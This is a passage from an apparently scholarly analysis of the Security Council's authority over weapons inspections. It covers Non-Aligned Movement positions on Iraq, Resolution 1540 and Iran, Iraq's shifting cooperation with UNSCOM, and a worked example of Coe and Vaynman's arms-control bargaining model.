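| Zaire | For, as a sponsor | Appropriate, given the danger | None |
| Côte d'Ivoire | For | No specific comment | None |

None of the seven objected to inspectors entering Iraq, but the border was more contentious. Ecuador's ambassador said his country would have opposed only the boundary paragraphs if the Council had voted paragraph by paragraph. He argued that Chapter VII could not give the Council more powers than the Charter contained. India accepted the boundary section because Iraq and Kuwait had already agreed on the line in 1963 and registered the agreement with the UN, so in its view the Council was recognising an existing border rather than drawing one.

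Cuba made the broadest legal case. Its ambassador, Ricardo Alarcón de Quesada, argued that the Council had imposed sanctions to get Iraq out of Kuwait and should have ended them when Iraq left. He accepted that Kuwait deserved full compensation but said that the International Court of Justice should decide the claims. Yemen made the same point about the Court. Cuba objected that the Council was doing things the Charter had not assigned to it, and would presumably have done so even if Iraq had welcomed the inspectors.

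India came closest to rejecting an imposed regime in principle. Its ambassador said that regional arrangements for peace had to come from the "free and sovereign will" of the countries concerned, and that it was not legitimate to make them under the mandatory provisions of Chapter VII. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what the Council was about to do to Iraq. India still voted for the resolution, after it had won some changes to the text and the sponsors had assured it that the situation was unique. Zimbabwe's representative likewise said that some of the provisions would ordinarily have caused "enormous discomfort". The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, told the Council that the resolution was tailored exclusively to these circumstances.

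So the non-aligned members whose votes carried the resolution were voting for an exception. Their votes are good evidence that they thought the Council could disarm a state that had just annexed its neighbour, but only weak evidence that they would accept imposed inspection elsewhere. Some may also have voted out of caution, since other poor members of the Council had seen the United States cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against authorising force the previous November.

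### What the Movement asked of Iraq

The Movement's leaders did not take Iraq's side when they met at Jakarta in September 1992, while Iraq was still refusing to accept long-term monitoring. In their final document, which the United Nations circulated that November, the leaders reiterated their "continued support for the full implementation" of the Council's resolutions on the region. The passage on Iraq and Kuwait mentions missing persons, prisoners and the suffering caused by the war, but it contains no complaint about inspectors and no call to lift the embargo.

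Elsewhere in the same document, the leaders welcomed "decisive progress" on verification and on-site inspection in arms agreements, and proposed a UN satellite verification system that would give all states equal access to its information. The proposal was not about Iraq, but it would have addressed one of Iraq's better complaints, that the inspectors depended on American aircraft and intelligence.

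The Durban summit met in late August and early September 1998, a few weeks after Iraq had suspended most of its cooperation with UNSCOM. According to a United Nations (1998) summary of September's General Assembly debate, Kuwait's deputy prime minister said the Movement had stressed that Iraq needed to finish carrying out the Security Council's resolutions. Kuwait had a strong interest in presenting the Movement's position this way, but a statement the Movement issued three months later supports its account.

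South Africa, which then chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, published the Movement's *Situation in Iraq* (1998) on 18 December, while American and British aircraft were bombing Iraq. The statement deplored military action by individual countries without the Security Council's authority and called for the strikes to stop at once. It also called "full implementation of all relevant Security Council resolutions by all Parties" the only way to a durable peace.

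The words "by all Parties" made the sentence easier for Iraq to accept, because it could read them as a reminder of the Council's promise to end the export ban, while Kuwait could read them as a demand that Iraq disarm. Under either reading, the resolutions still bound Iraq, which by 1998 was finding reasons not to carry them out.

When the Movement's leaders met at the Kuala Lumpur summit in February 2003, UNMOVIC's inspectors were at work in Iraq and an American invasion looked likely. The leaders issued a separate statement on Iraq. They welcomed Iraq's decision to let the inspectors return and called on it to keep complying actively with Resolution 1441, which its foreign minister had attacked three months before. They hoped that compliance would lead to the lifting of sanctions and keep the peace. *NAM rejects war on Iraq without UN approval*, a report from the summit in the Pakistani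 newspaper Dawn, quotes an Iraqi speaker as promising more help with verification if the UN asked for details.

Many of these governments presumably backed inspection partly to avoid war. But the Movement took much the same position in 1992, when that motive was weaker, so the wish to avoid war cannot be the whole explanation.

### Sanctions

The Movement's members were much closer to Iraq's position on sanctions, objecting to those that hurt civilians or had no clear end. But they did not reject sanctions in principle. At Jakarta they regretted that some countries had lifted measures against South Africa too early, and they supported "stringent economic sanctions" against any faction that blocked elections in Liberia.

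Yemen's ambassador asked in 1991 why Iraqis could not import books, cooking utensils, spare parts for bicycles and toys. India wanted the Council to lift all non-military sanctions as soon as Iraq accepted Resolution 687, which would have removed most of the pressure on Iraq to let the inspectors finish. The sponsors disagreed with India about how to run an imposed regime, because they wanted the embargo as an incentive for disarmament. Iraq's obstruction over the following years suggests that India was too optimistic in expecting inspection to work largely without the embargo, although the embargo did not produce full cooperation either.

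The sanctions on Iraq also had economic costs for the movement's members. Cuba's ambassador reminded the Council that 21 states, three of them Council members, had recently written to it about the damage to their economies. Article 50 of the Charter lets such states consult the Council but does not promise them any money. Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement (1997) asked for a fund to help these countries.

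The Movement later turned its complaint about open-ended sanctions into a general demand for time limits. In the Assembly debate of September 1998, Liberia's speaker asked for definite time frames, specified targets and exemptions in all future sanctions. By the Havana summit of 2006, the Movement's leaders were also asking for clear objectives and a specified period. When sanctions last until the Council ends them, one permanent member can keep them in place by veto, as the United States could with Iraq. Under a time limit, one permanent member could still have decided the outcome by vetoing renewal, and a state with a friendly permanent member could have waited for the sanctions to lapse.

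### Force without authorisation

The Movement objected most consistently to states using force without the Security Council's approval. At Durban in 1998 the leaders condemned all unilateral military action, or threats of it, against members' sovereignty. Sudan's ambassador sent the text of this condemnation to the Council the same month, after American missiles had destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum (Erwa, 1998). In 2004, the year after the invasion of Iraq, the Movement's ministers expressed strong concern about "unilaterally imposed methods" in their *Durban Declaration on Multilateralism*.

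This was something Iraq could use against the United States, but it helped Iraq much less against the Council. To say that bombing is wrong because the Council did not authorise it is to accept that the Council's authorisation matters. The December 1998 statement defends the Council's authority against two permanent members that were acting without it. (Yemen went further in 1991. Its ambassador complained that even with authorisation the Council had given "unlimited authority to an unlimited number of countries".)

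In early 2003 the Movement's members had the votes to act on this view. The United States, Britain and Spain had proposed a second resolution on Iraq, and Dawn counted six NAM members on the Council: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Pakistan and Syria. Besides their own votes, the three sponsors could rely only on Bulgaria's, so they needed five more. They failed to get them and withdrew the resolution. France had also threatened a veto, so the non-aligned members' opposition was not the only reason the resolution failed. But several of these members withheld their support even though they depended on American aid or trade, and they continued to support the inspections.

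### Unequal enforcement

The Movement fully shared Iraq's complaint about Israel. At Jakarta its leaders called for "urgent action" to bring Israel into the NPT and place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, citing Resolution 487. They also worried that a few states were dominating the Security Council and might use it to force their wishes on weaker ones, and they asked for a review of the veto.

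Their remedy, however, was different from Iraq's. Iraq used the double standard to argue that it should not have to disarm alone. At Jakarta the Movement said that the Council would gain moral authority by implementing its resolutions fully and without selectivity, which means more enforcement. At Durban the leaders called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East "in accordance with" Resolution 487 and Resolution 687, the text that had imposed inspection on Iraq (Jele, 1998, *Letter dated 7 October 1998 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa*). They could hardly have cited Resolution 687 against Israel while holding that it did not bind Iraq.

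Non-aligned states also objected to inequality within treaties they had chosen to join. The Durban extracts in Disarmament Diplomacy's *NAM Summit* (1998) call it "highly discriminatory" that the nuclear-weapon states monopolise the right to own nuclear weapons. The NPT's non-nuclear members had specifically consented to the treaty, and nearly all of them stayed in it, but they still found its inequality unacceptable.

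The Movement was selective too. India and Pakistan, both members, had tested nuclear weapons four months before the Durban summit. The leaders "noted the complexities" arising from the tests and gave the two countries credit for promising restraint. In the same document they condemned Israel, which had not announced a test, for developing and stockpiling nuclear arms. This selectivity weakens the Movement as a judge of fairness, but it does not refute its complaint. A body that decides by consensus will be lenient with its members for much the same reason that the Council is lenient with states that have a veto or a protector.

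### The Council as a lawmaker

The dispute over Resolution 1540 was different because the resolution applied to every state rather than a particular country. The Council adopted it in April 2004, shortly after the world learned that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered all states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors. It also ordered them to secure the relevant materials, control their export, and report to a new committee within six months. States usually take on such duties by negotiating a treaty and deciding whether to join.

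About fifty governments spoke at an open meeting on 22 April, and several of the Movement's larger members attacked the idea. India warned that the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly if it legislated under Chapter VII, and said India would not accept obligations from treaties it had never joined. Indonesia argued that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Pakistan said that the Council could not legislate for the world and worried that a Chapter VII text might later serve as a pretext for sanctions or force. Critics pointed out that the five permanent members, which kept nuclear weapons themselves, would be supervising everyone else.

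Indonesia's argument is the clearest statement in this history that only specific consent counts. The obvious objection is that every UN member gave general consent under Article 25. A better version of the argument is that members gave this consent to a body that deals with particular crises, and that making permanent rules for everyone is a different kind of power. The Charter does not draw that distinction explicitly, but it can reasonably be read that way, since it lets the Council respond to a "threat to the peace". The sponsors replied mainly that the danger was too urgent to wait for a treaty.

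Six days later the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. All six NAM members then on the Council voted for it, including Pakistan, and the Philippines was a sponsor. The sponsors had added a paragraph stating that nothing in the resolution would alter states' obligations under the existing weapons treaties or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW. Algeria's ambassador said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the gap in the law and the gravity of the threat justified an exception. India and Zimbabwe had used much the same reasoning in 1991. When governments repeatedly accept such exceptions, they start to look like a practice, and at Havana in 2006 the Movement cautioned the Council against continuing to define what laws member states must pass.

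### The IAEA and Iran

The Movement prefers the IAEA to the Council as a nuclear inspector. It regularly calls the Agency the "sole competent authority" for verifying whether states keep their safeguards obligations. The preference makes sense because the IAEA works from agreements that each state has signed, and no member has a veto on its Board, where developing countries hold many of the seats. But members did not trust the Agency completely. Disarmament Diplomacy records that at Durban they rejected attempts to use the Agency's technical aid programme for political ends.

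Iran's case tested this preference because it moved from the IAEA to the Council in 2006. That September, the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement met in Havana, reaffirmed the positions of all thirteen earlier summits and issued a statement on Iran. They defended every state's right to peaceful nuclear technology and distinguished a state's legal obligations from the steps it takes voluntarily to build confidence. They wanted the IAEA to settle the outstanding questions on technical and legal grounds, without outside pressure. They encouraged Iran to cooperate "actively and fully" with the Agency, just as they had earlier asked Iraq to carry out the Council's resolutions.

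The Movement treated Iran more favourably than it had ever treated Iraq. One reason seems to be that Iran had not invaded anyone. Another is that Iran's offence concerned the details of an agreement with an agency that was still working in the country, so members could point to inspection by consent as the alternative to the Council.

NAM members' votes were less favourable to Iran than their statements. When the IAEA's Board voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, India and Egypt were among the NAM members in favour, and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. In December, three months after the Havana statement, all five NAM members on the Council voted for the first sanctions on Iran.

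The same gap appeared in 2025. On 19 September six members of the Movement split when the Council voted on whether to keep its old sanctions on Iran lifted. Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep them lifted, Guyana abstained, and Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted with the Western members to let them return. A month later the Movement's ministers met in Uganda, where their Kampala declaration (Non-Aligned Movement, 2025) reaffirmed its commitment to sovereign equality and "non-interference in the internal affairs" of states. Iran's foreign ministry said the meeting's longer final document backed its view that the Council's resolution on the nuclear deal had to expire on schedule that October.

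A government risks little by signing a general defence of sovereignty at a summit. When it votes in the Council, it may lose aid or the goodwill of a powerful state, and it must also decide whether it really wants the inspected state to win. Neither the signature nor the vote purely reflects what a government believes, but predictions of these governments' behaviour based on the Movement's communiqués would often have been wrong.

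### Do critics disobey?

In *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (2015), the political scientists Martin Binder and Monika Heupel tried to measure the Council's standing from the judgments governments expressed about it in General Assembly debates between 1991 and 2009. They coded each judgment as positive or negative, and by whether it concerned the Council's adherence to its legal mandate, its decision-making or its performance. Negative judgments far outnumbered positive ones. Most of the criticism concerned procedure, such as who sits on the Council and how openly it works. Performance came second, and few speakers discussed legality. Binder and Heupel concluded that the Council had a legitimacy deficit but was not in outright crisis, because it still had a low and fairly stable level of support.

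The study covers many more governments than the handful that made speeches about Iraq. Its weakness is that governments go to such debates to complain, and some criticize the Council because they want a seat on it. Hurd defines legitimacy as a belief that one ought to obey, and a government may hold that belief even if it thinks the Council is badly composed. To find out whether critics hold it, we have to look at what they do when the Council orders something they have said it had no right to order.

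Resolution 1540 offers a rough test of whether states that objected to the Council's role refused to comply, since the Council required every state to report. The committee had received first reports from 129 states by April 2006, 155 by mid-2008 and 176 by the end of 2016, out of 193 UN members. India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Egypt, Cuba and Iran all reported, though they had criticised the Council's role. Most of the states that had not reported were small or poor, many of them African, and had taken little part in the argument. A shortage of officials explains this pattern much better than principled resistance does. North Korea, which also failed to report, is an exception, but it was defying the Council on much larger matters.

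The laws that the critics passed are better evidence than their reports, since a report is easy to write. Pakistan adopted a new export control act in September 2004, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction the following year. Despite the two countries' objections, both laws did roughly what the Council had ordered. But Pakistan was under heavy American pressure after the Khan affair, and India was negotiating for access to American nuclear technology, so we cannot tell whether they complied because they accepted the Council's authority or because it suited them. Resolution 1540 also did not provide for factory inspections, which would have been harder to accept.

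Criticism did turn into disobedience over Libya. The Council had banned flights to and from the country in 1992 to make it hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, nearly all of whose members also belonged to the NAM, announced that its members would stop complying from September unless Britain and the United States agreed to a trial in a neutral country. It immediately exempted humanitarian and religious flights from the ban, and several African presidents flew to Tripoli. In August the two governments accepted a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. They had other reasons to compromise, including pressure from the victims' families, but support for the sanctions was plainly failing. The African states had complained but obeyed for six years. They refused to keep enforcing a punishment with no end date after Libya had offered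 a trial they considered fair.

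## Why did Iraq sometimes cooperate with inspectors and sometimes obstruct them?

Iraq's legal objections to inspection stayed much the same from 1991 to 2003, but it blocked inspectors, let them in, drove them out and let them back, so the objections alone cannot explain its behaviour. The table below covers eleven episodes. The rows up to July 1998 mostly follow the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work. The later rows draw mainly on the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion.

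| Date | Demand | Iraq's response | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | Let inspectors keep documents on the nuclear weapons programme | Held the team in a car park for four days | The Security Council threatened enforcement | The team left with the documents |
| July 1992 | Open the Agriculture Ministry, where UNSCOM expected to find weapons archives | Refused for three weeks | The Council declared a material breach; Iraq won a team with no inspectors from the wartime coalition | Entry, but Iraq had probably removed material first |
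| January 1993 | Let UNSCOM fly in on its own aircraft | Banned the flights | American, British and French air raids | Flights resumed |
| June–September 1993 | Accept cameras at two missile-engine test stands | Refused, despite a Council warning | Ekéus offered talks on all outstanding issues | Cameras running from 25 September |
| November 1993 | Accept long-term monitoring | Accepted | Months of talks, and hope of sanctions relief | Full-scale monitoring could begin |
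| October 1994 | Keep cooperating | Threatened to stop unless the oil embargo ended, and moved troops towards Kuwait | The United States sent troops; the Council demanded a withdrawal | Iraq pulled back and resumed work |
| August 1995 | Give a full account of past programmes | Dropped another threat to stop cooperating and handed over a mass of documents | The man who had run the programmes defected | Large disclosures and deeper suspicion |
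| March–June 1996 | Immediate access to sites linked to concealment | Delays of up to 17 hours, then refusals | Ekéus agreed to special rules for "sensitive sites" | Some entry, with new obstruction in 1997 |
| February 1998 | Open eight presidential sites | Refused | A memorandum with the UN Secretary-General, while the United States prepared air strikes | Inspectors had entered all eight by 4 April |
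| August–December 1998 | Continue inspections and settle the remaining weapons questions | Suspended inspections, then monitoring; backed down briefly under threat of attack | Hope of sanctions relief collapsed | Inspectors left, bombing followed, and none returned for almost four years |
| September 2002–March 2003 | Readmit inspectors, soon with wider powers | Agreed, and denied access to no site | The threat of invasion | Wide access, then invasion |

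Iraq usually gave way when an attack looked likely. Condemnation without a credible threat achieved much less. On 12 June 1996, Security Council Resolution 1060 demanded immediate access to every site, and the next day Iraq turned away another team of inspectors. But the threat of force did not always work. The political scientist Reid Pauly has studied the recordings that Saddam Hussein made of his own meetings, which American forces captured in 2003. According to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), Saddam expected bombing in late 1998 and chose it over further compliance.

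Threats also got inspectors into sites more reliably than they got them information. Before the car-park standoff, Iraqi officials had confiscated some of the documents the team had found. Evidence inside the Agriculture Ministry was consistent with Iraq having removed items while it kept the inspectors waiting.

Some confrontations were mainly about aims other than resisting inspection. *Iraq and UNSCOM* (Eisenstadt, 1997) interprets Iraq's defiance in January 1993 as an attempt to gain leverage over incoming US president Bill Clinton. Iraq was also challenging the no-fly zones and entering the demilitarised zone on the Kuwaiti border that month.

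### The bargain of November 1993

The camera dispute brought Iraq closer to consent than it came at any other point in the inspections. UNSCOM wanted to film two test stands around the clock to see whether Iraq was testing engines for banned missiles. Iraq replied that filming was long-term monitoring under Resolution 715, which it had not accepted. According to UNSCOM's *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993), Iraq wanted the inspectors to finish with its old weapons first, the Council to lift the oil embargo next, and monitoring to start only after that.

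UNSCOM's technicians waited in Iraq for a month and left without installing anything. Iraq then stopped a second team from sealing the test stands. In July Ekéus went to Baghdad and found a compromise in which UNSCOM would install the cameras but leave them off until the two sides had talked. In the meantime, Iraq would announce its tests and let inspectors watch. In return for a hearing on its complaints, Iraq said for the first time that it was ready to comply with the monitoring plans.

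Three rounds of talks followed. Ekéus refused to start the second round until the cameras were on. Iraq agreed, and they began running two days later. In October Iraq handed over a fuller account of its chemical weapons production and details of its foreign suppliers. It had first tried to get UNSCOM to declare the information adequate before seeing it.

UNSCOM's *Report on the high-level talks* (1993), which Iraq and the IAEA also signed, records Iraq's main requests and the replies. Iraq wanted the monitors to gradually adopt the methods of existing arms treaties. UNSCOM said it intended to work "in the same spirit" as those treaties but did not promise to change any particular method. Iraq also asked the inspectors to use Iraqi aircraft. UNSCOM offered to survey the aircraft in early 1994 and phase them in if they were adequate and the two sides trusted each other enough. On sovereignty,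 security and dignity, the inspectors promised to be as unintrusive as effective monitoring allowed. They also agreed to review the arrangements with Iraq, at first about every three months.

None of these concessions reduced the inspectors' access to sites or their legal powers. The most valuable was UNSCOM's statement that any minor unfinished checks on Iraq's past programmes need not delay a report under paragraph 22, the clause on ending the oil embargo. UNSCOM could not promise that the Council would act on the report.

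Before accepting, Tariq Aziz asked the members of the Council what they would require to lift the embargo. Iraq formally accepted on 26 November, in a letter in which its foreign minister hoped for relief "without obstacles, restrictions or additional conditions". Iraq made this concession to get the embargo lifted, but nobody had agreed to lift it by a particular date.

Iraq's cooperation with inspectors in the field improved a great deal. In October UNSCOM carried out its largest inspection so far, visiting more than 30 sites and areas and flying 28 missions with ground-penetrating radar to look for buried missiles. Iraq gave access to all the sites and areas, and the team found nothing banned. Iraq still refused some requests. When inspectors investigated an alleged chemical attack in the southern marshes, it would not let them question soldiers who had been nearby.

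Inspection procedures had become more respectful without reducing what the inspectors saw, so respect may have improved Iraq's compliance. But Iraq's hopes of selling oil again rose during the same months, and we cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

Despite this improvement, Iraq still did not tell the truth about its weapons programmes. UNSCOM was ready to conclude, subject to verification, that Iraq had disclosed everything required about its missiles and biological weapons, but Iraq was still denying that it had ever had an offensive biological programme, and did so until July 1995. Its delegates also said that its missile documents no longer existed. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that officers of the Special Republican Guard, one of the forces that protected Saddam, were keeping documents from the weapons programmes in a Baghdad safe house.

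The good relations lasted about ten months. UNSCOM finished destroying Iraq's large stocks of chemical agents in June 1994. But its September report to the Council disappointed Iraq, which set a deadline of 10 October for ending the embargo. In a recording that Pauly quotes, Saddam tells his advisers that the "clear objective" of moving troops towards Kuwait is to get sanctions lifted. He hoped to exploit a split in the Council, where France and Russia favoured easing sanctions in stages, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

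Monitoring survived this crisis and continued, with an interruption in late 1997, until 31 October 1998. Resolution 715 also required Iraq to pass a law against weapons work, which it did not do until February 2003. Iraq had accepted monitoring when doing so seemed likely to bring benefits, and it used its cooperation to bargain when those benefits did not come. We would expect this from a self-interested state, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Iraq had come to see the Council's order as legitimate.

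### From hidden papers to closed palaces

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and longtime head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government expected him to reveal everything he knew. Special Republican Guard soldiers had burned about a quarter of the hidden documents when someone thought of blaming Kamel for hiding them. The soldiers trucked the rest to his chicken farm by night, and Iraqi officials directed Ekéus there. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them.

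Iraq now admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that it had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb after invading Kuwait. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's leaders had organised the deception, and from 1996 it designed inspections to find documents and the people who had hidden them. These inspections took its teams to the Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization (SSO), which also protected Saddam.

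Iraq delayed these visits and then refused some. In June 1996 Ekéus agreed to special rules for sites that Iraq declared sensitive. Iraq would freeze all movement inside, a senior official would meet the team, and a small group of inspectors, usually four at first, would go in. The rules limited what foreigners saw, but they also gave Iraqis time to clear out a building. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside one such site filmed people moving files, burning papers and dumping ash into a river.

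The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* argues that renegotiated rules like these weakened the original inspections. The burned papers support this view. But Iraq had been turning teams away from such sites before the rules existed, so in 1996 UNSCOM realistically had to choose between restricted entry and another refusal, unless Council members were ready to use force.

By the end of 1997 Iraq had declared its presidential sites completely closed to inspectors. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and signed a memorandum covering eight of them. Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access, and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors, and Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, would head the group. The visits went ahead, and in May the Security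 Council ended its travel ban on Iraqi officials. As in 1993, Iraq had other reasons to cooperate besides the more respectful procedure. This time they were the threat of bombing and a promise of more frequent sanctions reviews.

But by then the main dispute was over what Iraq had done with its old weapons, which inspecting the palaces could not settle. In June 1998 news leaked that an American laboratory had found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads. Iraq said someone had tampered with the samples, and later tests in France and Switzerland were inconclusive. In July an inspector at Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a record of the chemical bombs Iraq had used against Iran, and Iraqi officials took it from the inspector.

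Aziz then demanded that Richard Butler, Ekéus's successor, certify that Iraq had disarmed. Butler refused, and Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August. Amir al-Sa'adi, a senior scientific adviser to Saddam, told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraqi officials "lost faith with UNSCOM after VX". The United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December to make it cooperate, but the bombing left the inspectors outside the country.

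### Pride, safety and the missing reward

Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC from 2000, thought pride might explain some of the obstruction. In Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, an interview from June 2003, he said he found it hard to understand why Iraq had quibbled over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty. He suggested that Iraqi officials were prepared to live by the resolutions "but not one inch longer". He had told his staff not to humiliate, harass or provoke anyone, and Iraq never denied UNMOVIC access, though it had denied UNSCOM access many times.

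This comparison is weaker than it looks, because UNMOVIC worked while an army was gathering on Iraq's border. Iraq had also accepted considerable humiliation before, whenever the alternative was an attack. Pride probably affected how Iraq gave in more than whether it did. By planting documents on a traitor's farm, the government could disclose them and still deny having hidden them. Blix tried to offer a similar way out in 2003, when Iraq set up commissions to look for leftover weapons and papers. He hoped they would let officials hand things over without losing face, but "nothing came of it", and by then there may have been little left to hand over.

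Blix presented the idea as speculation and mentioned another possibility, that Iraq wanted other countries to suspect it still had weapons. For years this was the usual explanation, and Saddam was supposedly trying to deter Iran. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the captured records.

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the later 1990s out of fear for Saddam's life and rule. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses his evidence to set out this argument. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents plan coups, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with them. Iraq's Special Security Organization both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so an inspector who learned how it hid documents might also learn how to get past his guards. Almost all the blocked visits involved sites tied to Saddam's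 security. In recordings of their discussions, Iraqi officials consider whether agreeing to a request would endanger the regime.

The fear also predated the palace disputes. During the 1993 talks, UNSCOM recorded that one of Iraq's main concerns was that open-ended monitoring might endanger "the safety of the Iraqi leadership". The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam's son Qusay had ordered SSO officers to hide staff lists, war plans and anything about the family when inspectors came. The officers kept the papers at home and brought them back afterwards.

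The same office guarded the president and the weapons secrets, so the pattern of blocked sites does not by itself show which one Iraq was protecting. While UNSCOM was still at work, the Washington Institute thought Iraq was protecting both. We now know that Iraq had no stockpiles to protect in the late 1990s, which makes Koblentz's explanation more plausible for those years. But that explanation does not account for the fight over the Air Force document. Iraqi officials said afterwards that they had feared Iran would use such records to claim compensation for chemical attacks.

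A third explanation is that Iraq saw no way to benefit from honesty. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, points out that each new admission made the Council less likely to lift sanctions, while continued denial also kept them in place. In 1995, Iraq made its largest disclosure, and the inspectors and foreign governments took it as proof of how skilfully Iraq could lie. According to a 2004 CIA review cited by Pauly, the disclosure was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and major concealment operations ended in 1995.

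The tapes support this explanation well. Saddam and his advisers repeatedly agreed to admit only what the inspectors already knew. By early 1996 he was describing Iraq's choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In 1998, a week before he ended cooperation, he assured his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". The searches after 2003 support that claim, which suggests he was not lying to them. Ekéus later supported Saddam's view that sanctions would stay either way, saying that lifting them had been politically untenable for American leaders.

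Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam had trouble controlling his own officials. Details from the Iraq Survey Group show that an official with a compromising file could not easily know whether it was safer to surrender it or burn it. In 1997 the minister for military industry made employees certify, on pain of death, that they were keeping no weapons documents. The following year, the brigadier who had failed to hide the Air Force document went to prison for it.

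Pauly accepts this account but puts more of the blame on the governments applying the pressure, because they never credibly promised to stop. He also admits that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect a reward. Fear of invasion explains that decision better. The theory also works less well for 1991, when Iraq hid real weapons for several months before secretly destroying them, and some officials hoped to restart the programmes.

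Former officials told the Survey Group that Saddam still meant to restart his weapons programs once sanctions ended. These officials were prisoners, and some were inferring his wishes. But their claim fits his efforts to keep his weapons scientists together, and it means that the inspectors were partly right to be suspicious. Reason's *The WMD Side of the Sanctions Debate* quotes the Group's summary, which combines most of these motives: Saddam wanted sanctions lifted and his regime secure, with as little intrusion and "loss of face" as possible. The lack of reward for cooperating seems to best explain when Iraq stopped, while its choice of which sites to close to inspectors is best explained by the regime's concern for its own safety.

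### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman generalize the worry about safety into a theory of why states so rarely agree to limit arms. In their model, state A fears that state B will arm. The two bargain over something worth 1 in each round, and both value the next round at a fraction *δ* of the present one. B can spend *k* trying to build a new weapon, which works with probability *λ*. If it works, A knows at once, and B can demand much more. If it fails, A discovers the attempt with probability *τ*. B can raise *τ* by admitting inspectors, but they may also learn things that would help A in a war. A may attack at the start of any round, and war destroys part of what the two could have shared.

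A lasting deal has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that B must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is the value the two sides save by avoiding the punishment for cheating, and *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than after being punished. The left side is the most A can threaten to take away, weighted by the chance that the cheating is detected.

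The *security requirement* is that both sides prefer the deal to breaking it openly. A could attack in the next round, using what the inspectors have learned. B could throw the inspectors out and start arming. If the combined value of these two options, plus the value of 1 available in the current round, exceeds the total value of peace, no division of the benefits will satisfy both sides.

For example, suppose *δ* is 0.9, so permanent peace is worth 10 in total. War is worth 5 to A and 2 to B, which is 3 less than peace. A newly armed B could get 8. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 0.3 chance of success.

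Suppose A's spies would catch 20% of failed attempts without inspectors. B's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 2) − 0.1, or 1.52. Its expected loss is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) × 3, or 1.19. So B would cheat, and because A knows this, there is no deal.

If B admits inspectors who would catch 80% of failed attempts but learn nothing else useful, the expected loss rises to 2.32, so B no longer gains by cheating. A's option of attacking in the next round is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. B's option of excluding inspectors and arming is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2) − 0.1, or 3.32. These two values plus the current round's 1 total 8.82, which is less than 10, so a deal is possible.

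Finally, suppose the same inspectors also learn where B's leader sleeps and how the guards work. War is now worth 7 to A and nothing to B. B would still lose more by cheating (2.32) than it would gain (2.06). But the value to A of attacking has risen to 6.3, and the total is 10.62. A can no longer be trusted to keep the peace, so B is better off keeping the inspectors out, even if it would have kept its promise not to arm.

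| Case | Chance of catching a failed attempt | B's gain from cheating | B's loss from cheating | Security total (limit 10) | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 20% | 1.52 | 1.19 | Not relevant | No |
| Inspectors learn only about arms | 80% | 1.52 | 2.32 | 8.82 | Yes |
| Inspectors also learn how to attack | 80% | 2.06 | 2.32 | 10.62 | No |

The model does not include the source of the inspectors' authority, so a treaty inspector who leaks secrets is as dangerous to B as one sent by the Security Council. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could solve the problem by reporting only whether B was complying, provided both sides trusted it. Iraq had good reason not to trust such a body after UNSCOM was used for spying.

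The model fits Iraq from 1996 to 1998, when it had no banned stockpiles but still refused to open its most sensitive sites. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. This seems too strong, because it leaves out Iraq's fear of Iranian claims and the years when it was hiding real secrets. They also argue that thorough enough inspections could have satisfied the United States, since the Iraq Survey Group later established the truth at modest cost. But the Group worked in an occupied country, with Saddam's senior officials in custody. Inspectors working while his government was in power could not have had the same freedom to search and question people.

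### Disarmed but not believed

The inspection of Iraq was a success, judged by the weapons it removed. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991, and UNSCOM destroyed most of the rest. Blix told Arms Control Today that UNSCOM did the vast majority of its weapons destruction before the end of 1994. After that it mostly dealt with equipment and buildings, including Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, which it had demolished by June 1996. American troops later found thousands of chemical munitions from before 1991, but nobody found a usable stockpile or an active programme to build one.

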